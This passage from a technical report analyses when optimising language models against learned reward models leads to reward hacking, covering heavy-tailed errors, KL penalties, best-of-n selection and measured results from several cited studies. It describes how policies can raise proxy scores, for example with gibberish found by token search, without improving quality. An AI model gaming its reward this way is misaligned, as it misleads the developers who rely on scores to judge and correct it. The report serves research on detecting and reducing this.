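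Fadhel and colleagues improved the results by first training the proxy on artificial targets. They fitted Gaussian processes to the few known designs, followed the slopes of the fitted functions up and down, and trained the proxy to adapt quickly to the slopes along these paths, before adjusting it to the real data. This method ranked first on four of the six problems and second on the other two. However, each score was the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs. This scoring favours methods with varied proposals and gives little information about the target value at the proxy's own best point.

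*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses unreliable slopes differently, by flattening the reward model with respect to both the image and the model's weights and then following the slopes of the flattened version. Combining the two kinds of flattening reduced reward hacking more than either did alone. Reward hacking here means that the score rises without a visible improvement in the images. The Gaussian model would predict this reduction if the reward model's errors vary over shorter distances than image quality does, but the result does not establish that they do.

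## How well random fields describe learned reward models

A reward model is fitted to data, so the Gaussian model describes it only if its errors resemble a Gaussian field. The errors must have normal tails, the same variance for every response, no dependence on the target, no preferred directions, and a single correlation length. A researcher can test each condition by scoring many responses with both the reward model and a trusted measure of quality, then studying the differences. Derivations and figures without a named source are original to this report.

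One experiment shows that at least one of the five fails. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters answer questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They sampled up to 512 responses to each question and kept the one that an open reward model scored highest. The target was whether the answer was correct. They also tried two selection rules that use a measure of how familiar a response is. To get this measure, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K questions. If the second network predicts a response's features badly, the response is unlike the ordinary ones.

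| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak and at n = 512 | MATH-500, peak and at n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak and at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Most familiar response | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Highest reward after a penalty for unfamiliarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

### Why a Gaussian pair cannot produce the fall

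If the proxy and target are jointly normal with a fixed positive correlation ρ, the expected target stays proportional to the expected proxy score under both best-of-n and tilting, so it never falls as selection gets stronger.

Correctness is a yes-or-no quantity and cannot be normal, but this does not rescue the model. Suppose a response is correct when a hidden quality V exceeds some level c, and V and the proxy are standardised and jointly normal. The probability of a correct answer at proxy score u is then

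Φ((ρu − c) / √(1 − ρ²)),

which rises with u whenever ρ is positive. More candidates can only raise the accuracy.

An average accuracy curve that rises and then falls is compatible with a Gaussian pair for each question, because ρ may be positive for some questions and negative for others. Suppose single responses are correct 70 per cent of the time on every question, with ρ = 0.5 for seven questions in ten and ρ = −0.5 for the rest. The average accuracy then rises to about 76 per cent at n = 8 and falls to about 73 per cent at n = 512, because accuracy on the questions with positive ρ soon approaches 100 per cent while accuracy on the others keeps falling. Only curves for individual questions could rule this explanation out. For BIG-Bench Hard it is strained. Questions with positive ρ can only improve with n, so they can have contributed at most 1.7 percentage points to the accuracy of single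 responses, and the reward model would have to be misleading on nearly all the other questions that the language model could answer.

### Tails

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, argued that the outcome of strong selection depends on the tails of the error. Suppose a proxy U is the sum of a target V and an independent error W, and we keep only responses with U above a high threshold. Most of these responses reach the threshold in the most probable way. If V and W are both standard normal, the joint density is lower by a factor of e^32 when one part is 8 and the other is 0 than when both are 0, but by only e^16 when each is 4. High scores therefore come from both parts. If the densities instead fall like exp(−√x), these factors become e^2.8 and e^4, so high scores nearly always come from one part alone, which is the error if it has the heavier tail.

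A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected target returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises, provided that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and that its tail outweighs the target's by more than a linear factor. The tail of a heavy-tailed error is so flat near a distant threshold that a response with V = 1 has hardly a better chance of passing than one with V = −1. Selection therefore barely changes the distribution of V among target values of ordinary size. Larger target values contribute almost nothing, because a high score is more likely to come from a very high error.

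For example, suppose the target V is standard normal and the error W has a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, so that W has variance 3 and the correlation ρ is 0.5. The expected target among responses above the threshold rises to about 0.9 for thresholds between 2 and 3, then falls to 0.77 at a threshold of 4, 0.31 at 10 and 0.1 at 30. If the error were normal with the same variance, the expected target would be 2.6 at a threshold of 10.

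#### A KL penalty does not help

Developers limit the KL divergence from the starting model partly to contain errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues show that it cannot contain heavy-tailed ones: for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as small as one likes. Their construction raises the probability of exceeding a level t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean when t is large. The divergence is at most about

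(c/t) · ln(1/P(W > t)).

The divergence goes to zero for a heavy tail, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t, but it grows without limit for a normal tail, because the logarithm grows like t².

With the Student error above, a policy can raise the mean error by 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats if the error exceeds 1,000 in one response out of 150. If the policy instead produces errors above a million, more rarely, the same increase takes only 0.0002 nats. Normal error with the same variance would need 16.7 nats. The target's gain is at most σ_V√(2·KL), which is 0.02 standard deviations at 0.0002 nats. The result also applies to language models because they generate text by adding one token at a time to a fixed prefix, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished responses therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens.

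The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that when the penalty has a fixed weight, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the target could still rise. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence. A bounded reward would prevent the failure, but it may be wrong for other reasons. For example, bounding a trading system's reward removes its incentive to avoid enormous losses.

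Light tails give the opposite result. If V and W are independent, then exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λW), so tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V with the same λ would. The error uses up part of the KL budget but does not otherwise reduce the target. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the target and error are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, then the target under the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Their definition counts an exponential tail as light, but with exponential error no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough, so the theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential.

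#### Measured tails

They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a language model. The smaller model's scores were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores of the written responses. Starling's scores of the random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. One outlier could have come from a heavy-tailed distribution, although an estimate of the tail was consistent with a light one.

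Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the team also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly changing several tokens at once. The best string had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that produced this string one time in a hundred would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could gain a lot of average reward with little divergence.

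These measurements describe the proxy's tail rather than the error's, but two heavy-tailed parts would have to cancel in an unusual way to produce a light-tailed sum. The more serious limit is the range, because a sample of 16,000 contains few events rarer than one in 16,000. That corresponds to selection of about 9.7 nats, and reinforcement learning may go further. Normal tails look like an acceptable assumption within that range, but they don't explain the fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, which wouldn't have happened if the tails were light and the error were independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the error depends on the target, though they allow that the reward models used by Gao's team may have had heavier tails.

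### Error variance that changes between responses

A review under Thomas and Kwa's post objects to independence for a different reason, which is that a proxy usually works in the domain that suggested it and fails elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces indicate happy people today, but would indicate nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than humans. An expert's rating of a research plan is informative until the plan contains skilled manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa concede part of the point in their post, where they note that more complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate.

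The mildest version of this objection changes only the variance of the error, as in the previous section's example of two groups whose errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. Suppose now that only 5 per cent of responses, those unlike the training data, belong to the second group. The correlation over all responses is then 0.77, so the proxy looks good. Numerical integration gives these expected targets:

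| Number of responses | Choosing the highest proxy score | The same, leaving out the unusual responses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| 512 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| Million | about 1.3 | 4.34 |

With a few dozen responses, the highest-scoring one is usually ordinary. With 512, about 26 responses are unusual, and one of them nearly always scores highest. The shrinkage factor is 0.8 for ordinary responses and 0.1 for unusual ones, so the expected target value of the selected response falls even though its score is higher. This requires no heavy tail or bias, and the errors do not depend on the target.

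One could test for this in a real reward model by sorting responses by familiarity and comparing the spread of the errors in each group. Yu and colleagues did not report that comparison, but the effect of their penalty is consistent with this pattern. On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop between the peak and n = 512 from 7.7 points to 1.5, and it raised the peak. In one problem about how much laundry three people do, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 fell to 996th after the penalty. That response was long and detailed but mistook half of one person's laundry for half of another's.

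### Error that depends on the target

Unequal variance of this mild kind cannot explain everything in the first table. If the error is independent of the target V, a higher V raises the chance of a high proxy score, whatever the error's distribution. Any rule that favours higher proxy scores then gives an expected V at least as high as that of a random response, as Thomas and Kwa note for thresholds. The same holds if the error's variance differs between groups that have the same distribution of V. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard dropped to 1.7 per cent, so the errors must depend on the target unless a single random response is correct even less often.

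A second comparison in the same data supports this. With n = 1, all three rules return the same random response, so the accuracy of single responses cannot be much above 17.3 per cent, the lowest of the three peaks. But choosing the most familiar of 512 responses, ignoring the reward, gave 22.1 per cent. So familiar responses are correct more often than unfamiliar ones. If the reward model's errors are also larger for unfamiliar responses, its large errors tend to occur on low-quality responses.

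That combination can be very damaging even when the reward model is unbiased. Suppose half of all responses have target value V = 1 and the other half have V = −1. The reward model's error is normal with mean zero for both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for the good responses and 2 for the bad ones. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.53. Among responses with proxy scores above 1, the expected target is 0.52. The expected target falls to zero for scores above 3 and to −0.64 for scores above 4, and nearly every response with a score above 6 is bad.

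Kwa and colleagues give a related example in a footnote to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not sufficient for a good outcome. V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They state that the expected target goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but by this report's calculation it goes to 1. Among responses with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, and for normal errors that advantage grows as the threshold rises. The expected target is about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, 0.32 at 4 and 0.57 at 10. Their conclusion still holds, because the expected target rises no higher than 1 here, whereas it could grow without limit if the error were independent of V.

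One could measure this directly by grouping responses by true quality and comparing the mean and spread of the errors across groups. The high-scoring string from the tail measurements gives a hint of the result. Its log-probability is about −10 per token, roughly that of tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary, so it is presumably gibberish. Its reward was still well above that of an average response. Nearly all of that score must be error, so the error is large at the lowest level of quality.

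### Preferred directions

The way developers train reward models gives reason to doubt that the errors are isotropic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common reward model that turns a prompt and response into a long list of features (4,096 for some models with 7 billion parameters) and takes their weighted sum. Training compares pairs of responses, so it provides information about a feature's weight only if that feature differs between the two responses in at least some pairs.

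Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such weights, shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a feature varies independently of the others, its difference within a pair has standard deviation s, and most comparisons are close. With M comparisons, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 2/(s√M). A response whose feature value is z from the average therefore has an error of about

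2z / (s√M).

With 10,000 comparisons, the error is 0.02 at z = s and 2 at z = 100s. An error of 2 turns an even choice into an 88 per cent preference. The errors are thus largest along directions in which the training pairs hardly varied, which violates isotropy, and they grow with distance, which violates constant variance.

Yu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this situation. A response is a normally distributed vector of features. The true reward is linear and depends only on directions seen in training. The learned reward agrees with it there but also has arbitrary weights on the unseen directions. Write ε² for the variance of the score from the unseen directions divided by that from the seen ones. They prove that the best of N responses obtains a fraction

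1/√(1 + ε²)

of the highest true reward among the N. The proof takes the seen and unseen parts to be independent, and the fraction is then ρ, as for any list of Gaussian candidates. Both rewards keep growing like √(2 ln N), so in this model the target lags but never falls. If the two parts were correlated, ρ could be negative, but the target would then fall from the start and not after a peak. Preferred directions therefore cannot account for the measured fall unless another assumption fails too.

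The same paper proves that a penalty on the length of the unseen part corrects the lag. The penalty outweighs any error that the unseen weights can produce, and the shortfall stays below a constant that doesn't depend on N. But the constant grows with the number of unseen directions. If there are 100 of equal variance and ε = 1, the guarantee is better than plain best-of-n only above 10^150 responses. Here the length of the unseen part varies by only about 7 per cent between responses, so a penalty on it barely distinguishes between them. Yet in the experiments a similar penalty made a large difference with 512 responses. Real responses must therefore differ much more in familiarity than draws from one normal distribution would, which again suggests that the error's variance is far from constant.

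Another of their tests gives more specific evidence about direction. They measured familiarity in the same way, but used features from a random network instead of the reward model's own. At equal penalty weight, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9 per cent with random features and 81.0 per cent with the reward model's own, compared with 71.2 per cent without a penalty. One would expect a smaller difference between the two sets of features if errors grew equally with distance in every direction. However, random features may simply be a worse measure of familiarity, so the evidence is only suggestive.

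Some of the directions correspond to known surface features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, agreement with the user and formatting among the features that training exaggerates because they used to correlate with high scores. Regressing a reward model's error on such features would show what share of its variance they explain. A large share would rule out isotropy, because no single direction could explain much of the variance if thousands were equivalent. On its own, a bonus for length only wastes optimisation in a Gaussian model. It makes quality fall if quality peaks at some length, because the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond that peak.

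### A claim that there is only one turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take a different approach and make no assumption about the error at all. They replace each proxy score with its percentile q among the starting model's responses and let r(q) be the average target at that percentile. The expected target of best-of-n is then

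f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(q) n qⁿ⁻¹ dq.

Their theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative target, f has at most one turning point, so the target would improve throughout, worsen throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the peak in the last case the hacking threshold.

The theorem is false as stated. With r(q) = q − 1.8q² + 0.915q³, which is positive for all q > 0, f rises from 0.129 at n = 1 to 0.133 at n = 2, falls to 0.112 at n = 20, then rises towards 0.115 as n grows. The proof uses a result about averages of a fixed function under a changing distribution, but the function in the proof also changes with n.

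A narrower version does hold. Suppose r itself has a single peak, at percentile q₀. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(q) (−ln q) qⁿ dq.

Dividing the slope f′ by q₀ⁿ does not affect its sign, and it leaves each contribution multiplied by (q/q₀)ⁿ. The positive contributions come from q below q₀, so they shrink as n grows, while the negative ones come from q above q₀ and grow in magnitude. The slope can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative.

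In the Gaussian model r(q) is ρ times the normal quantile of q, which always increases, so there is no peak. With very large n the winner's percentile is close to 1, and the target falls only if r is declining there. Khalaf and colleagues likewise derive that the target can rise and then fall only if its average increases with the proxy at the bottom of the range and decreases at the top. To produce a peak, the model must therefore drop the assumption that the expected target is linear in the proxy score, whatever causes the nonlinearity. In the two-group example the relationship bends twice, and the expected target falls to about 0.7 near n = 512 and recovers to 1.3 at a million. A developer who found one peak there could not conclude that it was the only turning point.

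The theory gives a practical way to find the peak, by estimating r from the proxy and true scores of a sample of responses and then solving f′(n) = 0. Khalaf and colleagues tried this on small proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model that served as the true reward. In some training sets, a quarter of the labels were randomly flipped. For 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, some proxies showed the rise and fall, and the method located the peak. Apart from the flips, the labels came from the true reward itself, so the decline must have come from what the small networks failed to learn rather than from human bias.

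### Correlation length

The remaining assumption is the least tested, because none of the studies in this section measured how quickly a reward model's error changes as a response changes. Researchers could measure this by rewording responses. If two versions of a response mean the same and are equally well written, their target values are equal, so any difference between their proxy scores is error. Half the average squared difference estimates the variance of the part of the error that one rewording replaces. Repeating this with increasingly heavy rewording would show how the variance grows with distance, and so whether one correlation length is enough.

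The known errors of reward models suggest at least two length scales. A bonus for length or formatting survives most rewording, so this error varies slowly, and smoothing the proxy over similar responses would not remove it. The gibberish found by token search shows that swapping tokens can also raise the score without improving quality. But the search changed several tokens per step and ran for 1,000 steps, so its results do not establish how much a small change contributes. Methods that flatten a reward model or penalise steep rewards reduced reward hacking in the experiments described earlier, as expected if part of the error varied quickly.

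Even a small error in the proxy would matter to gradient methods if it varied quickly. Suppose error from rewording accounts for 5 per cent of a proxy's variance and the target for the other 95 per cent, and the error's correlation length is a tenth of the target's. The proxy and target values then have a correlation of 0.97, but their slopes have a correlation of only 0.40. Testing only best-of-n could miss such an error entirely.
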